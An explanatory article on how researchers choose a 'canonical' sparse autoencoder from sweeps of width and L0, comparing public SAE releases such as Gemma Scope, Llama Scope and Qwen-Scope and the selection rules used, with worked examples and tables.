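# How interpretability researchers choose a canonical sparse autoencoder from a hyperparameter sweep, and whether findings survive the choice

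## Sparse autoencoders and the settings that are swept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. An SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Developers usually train a batch of SAEs, varying the size of the set and the limit on how many directions are used at once. One SAE from the batch usually becomes the one that other people load, browse and cite, though another might have led to different findings.

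A single neuron, one entry in the list, is often a poor unit to study because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A leading hypothesis for the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space of 512 dimensions (the size in one of the small Pythia models that Cunningham and colleagues studied) has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the extra ones must overlap and interfere. The interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present on any one token.

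If the hypothesis is right, every activation is a weighted sum of a few unknown directions, and an SAE is a way to find them. Some of the directions SAEs find are convincing. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds to apostrophes. When they subtracted it, the model's prediction of "s", which often follows an apostrophe, fell the most.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

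Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind a public release of more than 2,000 SAEs from Google DeepMind, give the network in two lines:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the first line, multiplies the activation by a matrix with $M$ rows and adds an offset to produce $M$ scores. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero and leaves no negative values. The decoder multiplies each remaining nonzero value by its own direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), then adds the results and a fixed offset to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

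A latent is one score together with its direction, and the dictionary is the full set of directions. The width, $M$, is the number of latents and is normally much larger than $n$. Lieberum and colleagues reserve "feature" for a concept that the language model is supposed to represent. Earlier papers also used the word for latents, which obscures whether a given latent captures any such concept.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss:

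$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. $S$ is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a given training method and width, a developer usually can't make the decomposition sparser without making it less faithful. The loss function doesn't determine which balance between the two is best, so someone has to choose.

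### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose activations have three entries and the dictionary has four directions, each of length one:

- "blue" = (1, 0, 0)
- "square" = (0, 1, 0)
- "large" = (0, 0, 1)
- "blue square" = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3)

The table gives the best available decomposition of the activation (4, 4, −1) for each number of active latents, with the offsets set to zero. As in every SAE of this kind, no latent can take a negative value.

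| Active latents | Best decomposition | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 33 |
| 1 | 5 × "blue square" | (3.33, 3.33, 1.67) | 8 |
| 2 | 4 × "blue" + 4 × "square" | (4, 4, 0) | 1 |

With one latent, "blue" alone would leave an error of 17, so "blue square" is a much better choice. With two, the best pair doesn't include "blue square"; keeping it and adding "blue" would leave an error of 7.2. A third latent brings no improvement, because removing the remaining −1 would require a negative amount of some direction. For the same activation, a person who looks at the one-latent result would report that the model represents a blue square as a unit, while the two-latent result suggests a colour and a shape.

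Now let $S$ be the number of active latents. The value of λ then determines which concepts appear. The loss is 8 + λ with one latent and 1 + 2λ with two, so two latents give the lower loss when λ is below 7. One latent is best when λ is between 7 and 25, and above 25 reconstructing nothing gives the lowest loss.

Width can have a similar effect. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two fire on every coloured shape. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so only one needs to fire. A penalty on active latents therefore favours latents for combinations once the dictionary is wide enough to include them.

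The hand calculation makes an important simplification by keeping the four directions fixed. In practice, each setting gets its own training run, and the directions differ between runs.

### How each type of SAE sets its sparsity

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, and researchers usually report its average over many tokens. A lower L0 means sparser activations. The common types of SAE differ mainly in how a developer reaches a particular L0.

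The oldest type still in use applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Penalising L0 directly doesn't work here, because tiny changes to the weights don't change a count, so gradient-based training has no slope to use. Cunningham and colleagues instead penalised the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' values. This sum has a usable slope, but it penalises the size of the values as well as the number of active latents. For a single latent with a unit-length direction and a best value of $c$, the loss is lowest at $c - \lambda/2$. In the example, λ = 2 would lower "blue square" from 5 to 4, which makes the reconstruction worse without making it any sparser. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor lowers the L1 penalty and changes nothing else, so developers usually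 have to hold the decoder directions at length one. The developer also has to choose λ before training and learns the resulting L0 only afterwards.

TopK sets the L0 directly to $k$ by keeping the $k$ largest scores on each token and setting the others to zero, so the main loss is squared error alone. Makhzani and Frey (2013) devised the method for image data in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

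The encoder still has to learn which latents to keep, and the right choice depends on $k$, so an encoder that works well for one value of $k$ can work poorly for the next. Suppose each score in the example is just the overlap between the activation and the direction, which gives 4, 4, −1 and 5. With $k$ = 1, the encoder picks "blue square", which is the best choice. With $k$ = 2, it picks "blue square" and one of the two latents that score 4, and the error is 18.7, higher than with one latent.

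TopK also uses the same number of latents for every token, even uninformative ones. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the average is $k$ latents per token but the count on any one token can vary. Some tokens got a single latent and others more than 80. Since a user may want to run the SAE on one sentence, with no batch to compare against, the trained SAE uses a fixed cut-off, which Bussmann and colleagues estimate by averaging the smallest value kept in each of several batches.

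JumpReLU has a cut-off from the start, a separate one for each latent, and training adjusts it:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

Here $z$ is the score, $\theta$ is the latent's threshold, and $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Scores under the threshold become zero and scores over it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate the design with a latent whose score is high when its concept is present and low, though not always negative, when the concept is absent. ReLU keeps any of those low scores that are positive. Lowering the offset removes them but also reduces the high scores, which a threshold leaves unchanged.

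Their loss penalises L0 itself, which brings back the problem of a penalty with no slope. They get round it by looking at the average loss over many tokens, which does change smoothly with the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

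In this formula, $\pi_i(x)$ is the latent's score, $d_i$ is its direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often scores fall right at the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly removes the few firings just above it. Each removal worsens the reconstruction, which $I_i$ measures, and lowers the sparsity penalty by λ. The threshold stops moving when these two effects balance. Training replaces the exact gradient with an estimate from tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

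So λ again controls L0 only indirectly, and the relation varies between models. To match $k$ = 16, 32 and 64 with JumpReLU SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Readers can infer very little from λ alone, so developers describe a finished dictionary by the L0 it reached.

There is also a way to aim. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the plain penalty with one that grows as L0 departs from a target in either direction:

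$$\lambda \left( \frac{\lVert f(x) \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

Their SAEs came close to the targets. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used a similar quadratic penalty for Google's later release, so they vary the target instead of λ across a family. Training can still miss the target, however. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise added to the scores during training pushed them below their thresholds faster than the thresholds could adapt, and at the two noisiest settings a JumpReLU SAE with a target of 256 finished at 122 and 203. TopK and BatchTopK stayed at their set level by construction.

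*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the training guide for the open-source SAE library SAELens, describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as state of the art and L1 and plain TopK as legacy. It gives 100 as the default $k$ for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

### What a sweep varies and what it measures

A sweep is a set of SAEs that a developer trains identically except for one or two settings, most often width and L0. Developers compare these SAEs by how much the reconstruction loses, which they measure in two standard ways.

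The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than that guess. If the average activation in the worked example were zero, the one-latent reconstruction would have an FVU of 8/33, or about 0.24, and the two-latent reconstruction would have an FVU of about 0.03.

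Delta loss measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's output replaces the real activations at one place in the model. Because only the effect on prediction counts, a small error in the SAE's output can raise delta loss more than a large error that is irrelevant to prediction.

The page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, gives these figures for an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On average, about 80 of the latents are active, or roughly one in 200. The explained variance is 0.75, so the FVU is about 0.25. Splicing the SAE into the model raises its prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05, a delta loss of 0.11.

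The page also lists a score of 0.99 for preserved performance, but a high score of this kind can hide substantial damage. It compares the loss when the SAE's reconstruction is used with the loss when the activations are removed, which is 12.44 here. Gao and colleagues object that removing activations at such a central point damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

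FVU and delta loss can rank the same SAEs differently. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried, but did less harm to the model's predictions only at the sparsest level, $k$ = 16.

Width can overstate how many latents an SAE uses, because it includes latents that never fire. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents went dead during training, which they defined as not activating for 10 million tokens. Countermeasures reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

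Changing an SAE's width can also change its sparsity. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty and widths from 768 to 98,304. Mean squared error fell steadily as width increased, from 2.72 to 1.14. L0 was 35.2 in the narrowest dictionary and about 44 in the widest, so comparing these widths is partly a comparison of sparsity levels.

SAE papers usually plot FVU or delta loss against L0 for a whole sweep, which gives the sparsity–reconstruction curve. A better position on this plot does not necessarily mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k$ = 1 could have a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

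### Two meanings of "canonical"

The quick-start example in the SAELens documentation loads the file "layer_12/width_16k/canonical" from the release "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical". Here, "canonical" means the default. The path specifies a layer and a width but no L0, so anyone who copies the example gets a particular sparsity level without choosing it, and perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

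Leask and colleagues use "canonical" in a much stronger sense. They define canonical units as a set of features that is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). Their experiments are evidence against SAEs finding such units. If SAEs did find them, choosing from a sweep would be a technical matter, because one dictionary would be correct and its neighbours would approximate it.

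The label does not support the ambitious claim. A maintainer can attach it to any file, or move it from one file to another, without changing a direction in either dictionary. The four-latent dictionary from the example could carry the label, even though it is incomplete, since it cannot express the −1, and contains "blue square", which is exactly two thirds "blue", two thirds "square" and one third "large".

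Findings from a default dictionary can still be useful. In the example of colours and shapes, someone with the six-latent dictionary might claim that the model has information about blueness at this layer. The nine-latent dictionary would support that claim, because it has latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. The same person might also claim that blueness is a single unit in the model, but the nine-latent dictionary has no single latent for blueness. Real dictionaries have thousands of latents and nobody knows the true features in advance, so researchers have to test which of their claims from one dictionary they would also have made with another from the same sweep.

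## What released families publish and which setting they recommend

Training SAEs on every layer of a large language model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers download them from a few public releases. They can then compare only the SAEs that the developers chose to publish. Newcomers often choose among these based on a label, a sentence of advice or a line of sample code.

### Gemma Scope

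Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, on 31 July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both add their results. The release also covers a few layers of the 27B model and of the instruction-tuned 9B model, which was trained further to answer users' requests.

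The main release has more than 400 SAEs, counting each combination of model, layer, site and width once. It has more than 2,000 in total because each combination comes at several sparsity levels, about five on average. For example, Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, the file listing for the instruction-tuned 9B model, has five folders for layer 9 at a width of 16k. Their average L0s are 14, 26, 47, 88 and 186, so each level has about twice as many active latents as the one before.

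The levels come from training with different values of λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations at each site to the same average size so that a given λ would have a similar effect throughout the model. The resulting L0 still varies by layer, and the folder names give L0 but not λ.

A sweep like this needs many training runs on the same activations, so the team saved them to disk, about 100 tebibytes for a single site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and let several training jobs read from a shared buffer. Because the jobs ran at different speeds, they didn't all train on the same data, or in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth this. Two autoencoders from the sweep therefore differ in slightly more than λ, and some of what looks like an effect of sparsity could be ordinary variation between runs.

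Differences in training length also complicate comparisons between widths. SAEs with 16k latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, most wider ones on 8 billion, and those with about a million latents on 16 billion. A user who moves from 16k to 65k latents therefore also gets an SAE trained on twice as many tokens.

Most layers offer only two widths: 16k and 65k in the 2B model, 16k and 131k in the 9B model. One layer in each model (12 in the 2B, 20 in the 9B) has residual-stream SAEs at every doubling of width from 16k to 524k, with matching values of λ. Much of the research on how width changes a dictionary is possible only at these two layers. For example, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies the part of an activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct, focuses on them because they have the most SAEs.

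Lieberum and colleagues say a user might want the widest practicable dictionary because wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity. They also say this choice could be a mistake, because one latent in a narrow SAE often seems to split into several specialised latents in a wider one, and the extra latents may represent frequent combinations, like "blue square" in the worked example, instead of anything new. They consider it unclear whether this helps or harms practical uses, and they report "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for SAE quality in general. In the main text of their paper, they plot delta loss against L0 but don't recommend a point on the curve.

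On the project's landing page, Lieberum and colleagues say the public demo uses an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16k latents and an average L0 of 71. They don't explain the choice there.

### Where the "canonical" label came from

The "canonical" label appears to have come from the maintainers of SAELens, the library whose quick-start example loads a "canonical" file, and not from Google. Safety's *Sae-lens*, a copy of the library's change history on a security-scanning site, lists "add canonical saes" under version 3.14.0, when the maintainers were adding a more complete set of Gemma Scope SAEs. Neither that entry nor the SAELens quick-start page gives a rule for picking the canonical SAEs.

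Someone also had to choose which sparsity level to show on each Neuronpedia page, since a typical page name gives a layer, a site and a width but no L0. The people who chose for SAELens probably made this choice too. Neuronpedia describes itself and SAELens as one organisation, and Lieberum and colleagues thank two SAELens authors, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, for help with the Neuronpedia demo.

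Each Neuronpedia page has a configuration line that shows which file it uses. The page *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K*, which covers layer 9 of the 9B model, uses "average_l0_100". The page for layer 8, *gemma-2-9b · 8-gemmascope-res-16k*, uses "average_l0_99". The page *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k*, which covers a wider dictionary at the first layer, uses "average_l0_41".

These names suggest that the rule is simply to take the file whose L0 is nearest 100. If each level in the sweep has twice the L0 of the one below, the level nearest 100 can be anywhere from 67 to 133. The files at 99 and 100 therefore fit the rule, as do the demo file at 71 and the SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose L0 Neuronpedia measured at about 80. In the instruction-tuned sweep, the rule would pick the file at 88.

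The layer-0 file is harder to explain. It would be the nearest to 100 only if the sweep at that layer and width had no file with an L0 between 41 and 159. That could happen if the λ values that produce an L0 of 100 in the middle of the model produce a much lower L0 at the start. Someone might also have picked the file for another reason. The evidence therefore supports the view that the maintainers usually aimed for an L0 near 100, but doesn't show that they did so everywhere.

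A rule of this kind doesn't depend on reconstruction error, how interpretable the latents are, or performance on any task. It is useful for keeping sparsity roughly constant when a researcher compares layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* does something similar in its experiments on the effect of layer, using the SAE at each layer with the L0 closest to a chosen target. But a dictionary that is convenient for comparing layers isn't necessarily the best one for studying a single layer, and a newcomer could easily assume from the word "canonical" that somebody had found it to be the best.

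Even the number in the file name is approximate, because L0 depends on the text. Neuronpedia measured an L0 of 105.3 for the layer 9 file labeled 100. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 113.9 for the SAE with the same model, layer, width and label, on 128-token passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Three files for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, labeled 36, 70 and 107, had measured L0s of 38.3, 76.1 and 118.4. These differences of 5% to 14% are small compared with the gaps between labels, so the labels are good enough to tell files apart but less useful for matching two dictionaries exactly.

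The bigger problem arises when a paper doesn't report L0. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure bias in language models, identifies its two Gemma SAEs as "layer_25/width_16k/canonical" and "layer_41/width_16k/canonical". The paper uses SAEs of similar width for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B for comparability, but its table of settings lists width and not L0. To find the sparsity, a reader has to look up which files the labels pointed to at the time of the experiment.

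Other users pick their own level and report it. *RepBench* (2026), a study of how language models represent different capabilities, tests single latents at three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model, using files with L0 values of 47, 47 and 43. At layer 9, the file at 47 is the middle one of the five in Google's listing, while the "nearest 100" rule would have selected the file at 88. Two careful readers of the same release can therefore choose dictionaries whose L0 differs by almost a factor of two, and both can correctly call their choice the 16k Gemma Scope SAE for that layer.

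### Gemma Scope 2: explicit advice and a different example

Google's second release, from December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained the autoencoders towards target L0s, so every layer has the same nominal L0 levels and users don't have to search for the file with the closest L0. They also used a Matryoshka method, which trains the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct activations both alone and with the rest.

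The SAEs come in two groups. One covers every layer, with widths of 16k and 256k latents and target L0s of 10 and 100. The other covers only four layers per model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, with widths of 16k, 64k and 256k latents and L0s of 10, 50 and 150. For the residual stream, the second group also includes a width of 1 million latents at the same L0s, which makes 12 settings per layer, compared with four in the first group.

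On the page for the instruction-tuned 4B model, McDougall and colleagues recommend the four-layer group for anything except full circuit analysis, which traces a computation through many layers. For residual-stream SAEs, they generally recommend a width of 64k or 256k and a "medium" L0. They define medium as 30 to 60, "small" as 10 to 20 and "large" as 60 to 150. They say they recommend medium because it is "useful for most tasks", though the best choice may vary with the use. They also suggest browsing latents on Neuronpedia to get a sense of the alternatives.

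In their tests on Gemma 3 1B, higher L0s and wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, with no significant effect on an automated interpretability score. On those results alone, the best choice would be the widest dictionary with the highest L0. The advice to choose a middle setting must therefore have another basis, most likely experience with using the dictionaries. The technical paper also repeats the earlier warning that researchers don't agree on a metric of quality.

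The sample code on the same page doesn't follow this advice. It loads "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small", which has the narrowest width and the sparsest level available. It also specifies layer 12, but the technical paper lists the four-layer group for the 4B model as layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is in the group for the 270M and 12B models. The page also describes a 4B folder as containing SAEs for the 270M model, so someone probably adapted the text from another model's page and missed a few details. A user who corrects only the layer number will still load a 16k dictionary with a small L0.

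The recommended medium SAEs exist at only four layers per model, so a study of every layer has to use a target L0 of 10 or 100. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatically written descriptions of latents still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. It covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs with 16k latents and L0s between 10 and 20. The paper aims to audit "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use", and its setting is the one in the sample code, which is far from the recommended one. It also repeats the analysis on the 27B model with other widths and L0s, a check few users of a default dictionary can report, and finds that the main pattern holds.

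For one combination of width and L0 in each four-layer set, McDougall and colleagues also published SAEs with different random seeds. Researchers can therefore measure how much two dictionaries differ when only the seed changes, and compare that with the effect of changing the width or L0. This baseline covers only one setting in each set, however, and may differ at others.

McDougall and colleagues trained each SAE for an instruction-tuned model by starting from the SAE for the corresponding base model and training it further on chat data. If the same latent appears in both SAEs, some of the agreement comes from the shared starting point, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent runs.

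### Releases with one sparsity level, or one dictionary

Llama Scope covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, at the same three sites as Gemma Scope, and adds transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing activations. The release has two widths, 32K and 128K, which are 8 and 32 times the dimension of the activations. It has only one L0 per layer, so users have no L0 to choose. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* leaves Llama Scope out of its experiments on sparsity and width for this reason. A researcher can check a finding from a 32K dictionary at 128K, but would have to train a new SAE to check it at another sparsity.

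*Llama Scope* (2024) includes a table that compares its SAEs with others for large models. Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest is about 2,000 times as wide as the one in the SAELens example. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-4 have 128K, 1 million and 16 million latents and come from a layer about five sixths of the way through the model. The table has two rows about width and none about L0, but it lists the activation function, which is TopK for OpenAI and ReLU for Anthropic.

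Unlike the other suites, these two were trained on proprietary models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which makes it harder for other researchers to build on the work, as Lieberum and colleagues point out. Outsiders can't collect new activations to check whether a finding from the 34-million-latent dictionary also appears in the 4-million-latent one, so they depend on the comparisons each company made itself. OpenAI also trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, a model anyone can download. The SAELens maintainers added these SAEs to the library shortly before the canonical Gemma files.

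The simplest arrangement is one dictionary per layer. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* offers Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Users load one by naming the release and the place in the model, such as "blocks.5.hook_resid_post" for the residual stream after layer 5, without specifying a width or L0. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B come in two versions, one trained with the standard loss and one with a "snap" variant, which allows a limited comparison.

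When a release has only one dictionary per layer, researchers can't try several and report only the one with the most appealing latents. But they also can't tell whether a finding depends on that dictionary's width or L0 until someone trains another.

### Two families from 2026

In May 2026 the Qwen team at Alibaba released SAEs for all layers of seven of its models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups, two per model, with a total of 544 SAEs for the residual stream. All use TopK, with $k$ set to 50 or 100.

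For the five dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the two groups have the same width and differ only in $k$, so these pairs are well suited to checking whether a finding survives a change of sparsity. The width is always 16 times the size of the activations and ranges from 32K to 80K. The other two models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these, one group has 32K latents with $k$ = 50 and the other has 128K latents with $k$ = 100. If a latent appears in only one of the two dictionaries, researchers can't tell from the released files whether width or sparsity was responsible.

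The Qwen team says it added the extra width to capture finer-grained structure. In describing the training, the team doesn't explain why it chose 50 and 100, and it doesn't recommend one over the other.

It also doesn't state the cut-off the team used to discard activations with extremely large norms during training. The cut-off matters for reproducing the reconstruction figures, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had to try limits of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm to evaluate the dictionaries.

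A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from another Alibaba group, described a separate family of SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The group promised to release the weights in "the coming months". They chose JumpReLU partly because it had worked well in Gemma Scope, and they trained towards a target L0. For the 1.7B model, they included every combination of two widths (16K and 65K) and two L0s (80 and 160), so a user could vary either setting alone.

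He and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the usual preference for wide dictionaries. On attention outputs, the 65K SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently from layer to layer than the 16K SAEs did at the same L0, and at layer 2 they explained unusually little of the variance. He and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionaries split stable latents into less consistent pieces. They didn't test this explanation, and because they used the same learning rate and batch size for every SAE, the wider ones may instead have needed different training. Doubling the L0 from 80 to 160 generally reduced delta loss but had little effect on explained variance.

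Both families include dictionaries for Qwen3 1.7B, but they differ in four ways. *Qwen-Scope* uses the base model, TopK, 32K latents and $k$ of 50 or 100, while He and colleagues use the instruction-tuned model, JumpReLU, 16K or 65K latents and L0s of 80 or 160. If the same finding appeared in both, that would be fairly strong evidence that it doesn't depend on the dictionary, but a disagreement could come from any of the four differences.

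Newer models may have no released SAEs. *RepBench* notes that neither Gemma Scope release has SAEs for the Gemma 4 models that make up most of the paper's main comparison.

The table below compares the settings in each family of SAEs and any guidance on choosing among them.

| Release | Widths | Sparsity levels | Default or advice, with any stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Two on most layers (16k and 65k, or 16k and 131k); up to 1M on a few | About five L0s per combination, from a sweep of λ | None in the main text of the paper; SAELens labels one file "canonical", apparently the one with L0 nearest 100 |
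| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | 16k and 256k on all layers; 16k to 1M on four | Target L0s of 10 and 100 on all layers; 10, 50 and 150 on four | 64k or 256k with medium L0, as "useful for most tasks"; the sample code loads 16k with small L0 |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | 32K and 128K | One L0 per layer | No choice of sparsity |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 SAEs, 2024 | 128K, 1M and 16M | Set directly by TopK | Outsiders can't run the model |
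| Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, 2024 | 1M, 4M and 34M | Set indirectly by a penalty (ReLU) | Outsiders can't run the model |
| Matryoshka SAEs from LessWrong | One per layer in each version | One per layer in each version | The only file for that layer and version |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | 32K to 80K for dense models; 32K and 128K for mixtures of experts | $k$ = 50 and 100 | No recommended $k$; extra width for finer-grained structure |
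| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, 2026 | 16K and 65K for the 1.7B model | Target L0s of 80 and 160 | No recommended setting in the evaluation |

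## Rules for picking one setting from a sweep

Researchers use several rules to choose which dictionary to study from a sweep, and different rules can lead to very different dictionaries. The eight SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small are a convenient example because they differ only in width, and each was trained on 300 million tokens.

| Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
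|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

### Nearest to a target L0

The simplest rule is to fix an L0 in advance and take the dictionary closest to it. The canonical files in SAELens seem to follow this rule with a target of 100. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, train SAEs on robot-control networks and keep the λ that gives an average L0 closest to 50. Some of these networks produce movements with a separate "action expert", for which the target is about 80.

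People who use this rule assume that dictionaries with the same L0 describe activations in similar detail, and that the target suits the model. The rule provides no basis for choosing a particular target. In the GPT-2 table, a target of 40 selects width 1,536, which has an L0 of 39.5. A target of 100 results in a tie between widths 12,288 and 98,304, which both have an L0 of 43.9, far below the target.

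The SAE nearest to a target sparsity can therefore still be far from it. In the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the SAEs in their sweep that were closest to each desired sparsity. Leask and colleagues object that some of the SAEs compared directly in that paper had significantly different L0s.

### Lowest error at a fixed L0

Researchers can also compare only SAEs with the same L0 and keep the one that reconstructs activations best. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes the idea with a plot of error against L0, where the best SAEs lie towards the lower left. The SAEs that no other SAE beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. If only these two measures matter, a developer can discard any SAE off the frontier, but can't use the plot to choose among those on it.

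Two pairs of dictionaries in the GPT-2 table have matching L0s. At an L0 of 42.4, the error is 1.21 for width 49,152 and 1.89 for width 3,072. At 43.9, it is 1.14 for width 98,304 and 1.46 for width 12,288. The wider dictionary has the lower error in both pairs, and this rule generally favours the widest dictionary a developer can train. That makes sense only if the extra latents are worth having, which the "blue square" example gives some reason to doubt.

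Some researchers choose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error without fixing L0. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that reason through concepts people can name, sweeps five learning rates and five L1 penalties and compares the resulting SAEs by reconstruction error on a validation set. A weaker penalty usually lowers the error, so this rule tends to select the least sparse SAE in the sweep. This may do little harm there, because a separate algorithm later sets how many concepts describe each image, but it would be a poor way to choose a dictionary for people to read.

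### The bend in the curve

Statisticians often choose the number of clusters in a dataset by looking for an elbow, the point where adding another cluster stops helping much. For SAEs, the equivalent is a bend in the sparsity–reconstruction curve. If a network used about 50 features on every token, reconstruction error might fall quickly until L0 reached 50 and slowly after that.

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that whenever they varied the sparsity penalty, the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was smooth, without a "bump" or "knee". They took this as some evidence that there isn't a single correct way to decompose activations into a sparse set of directions, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

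Their caution seems right, because a single correct set of features could also produce a smooth curve. The number of features present could vary a lot between tokens, and some features could contribute far more to the activation than others. Averaging over many tokens would then smooth out any bend in the curve.

Even when a curve seems to bend, the location of the bend can depend on how the axes are scaled. The GPT-2 table has only one sparsity penalty, so it can't provide a sparsity–reconstruction curve, but the same method works for error against width. One common version draws a straight line from the first point to the last and picks the point furthest below it. That point is at a width of 6,144 if the width axis is logarithmic and 12,288 if it is linear. Successive doublings of width reduce the error by 0.50, 0.33, 0.26, 0.17, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.07, so there is no obvious place to stop.

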